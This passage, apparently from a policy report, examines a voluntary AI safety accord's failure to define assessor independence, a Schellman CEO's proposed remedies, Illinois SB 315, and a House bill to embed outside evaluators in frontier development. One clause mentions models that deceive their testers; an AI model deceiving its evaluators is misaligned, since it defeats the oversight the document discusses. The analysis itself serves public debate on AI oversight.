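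Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped to design its controls and agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before an assessment starts, and independent reviews of assessors' work.

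Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, the kind of service Desai's article discusses, so tighter rules could bring it customers. She is still right about the gap, which anyone can confirm from the accord's wording. Her interest matters more in judging her remedy. Compulsory accreditation might favour established assurance firms over small research groups like METR and Apollo Research, which know more about how models deceive their testers. But Desai recommends accreditation only "where appropriate" and accepts that an assessment needs the expertise of both groups.

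Until somebody fills the gap, a company has a wide choice of evaluators. OpenAI could perhaps name Transluce, even though Transluce is spending six weeks on only one set of tests. Another signatory could hire its usual accountants. The accord gives neither evaluator a right to particular records and doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. To show good faith, a company could publish the evaluator's name, conflicts of interest and scope of work on the day it signs the contract.

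The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Until then, it probably can't replace an Illinois audit, because it is voluntary and doesn't define independence. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if that document requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

### A proposal in Congress

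The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, could change the terms of access most directly. As Rubio-Licht described it in September 2026, the bill would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Inspectors could then observe training without an invitation, which neither SB 315 nor the accord guarantees. OpenAI supports the bill, but it is not law, so for now Apollo Research and other embedded evaluators in the United States have only the access their contracts give them.
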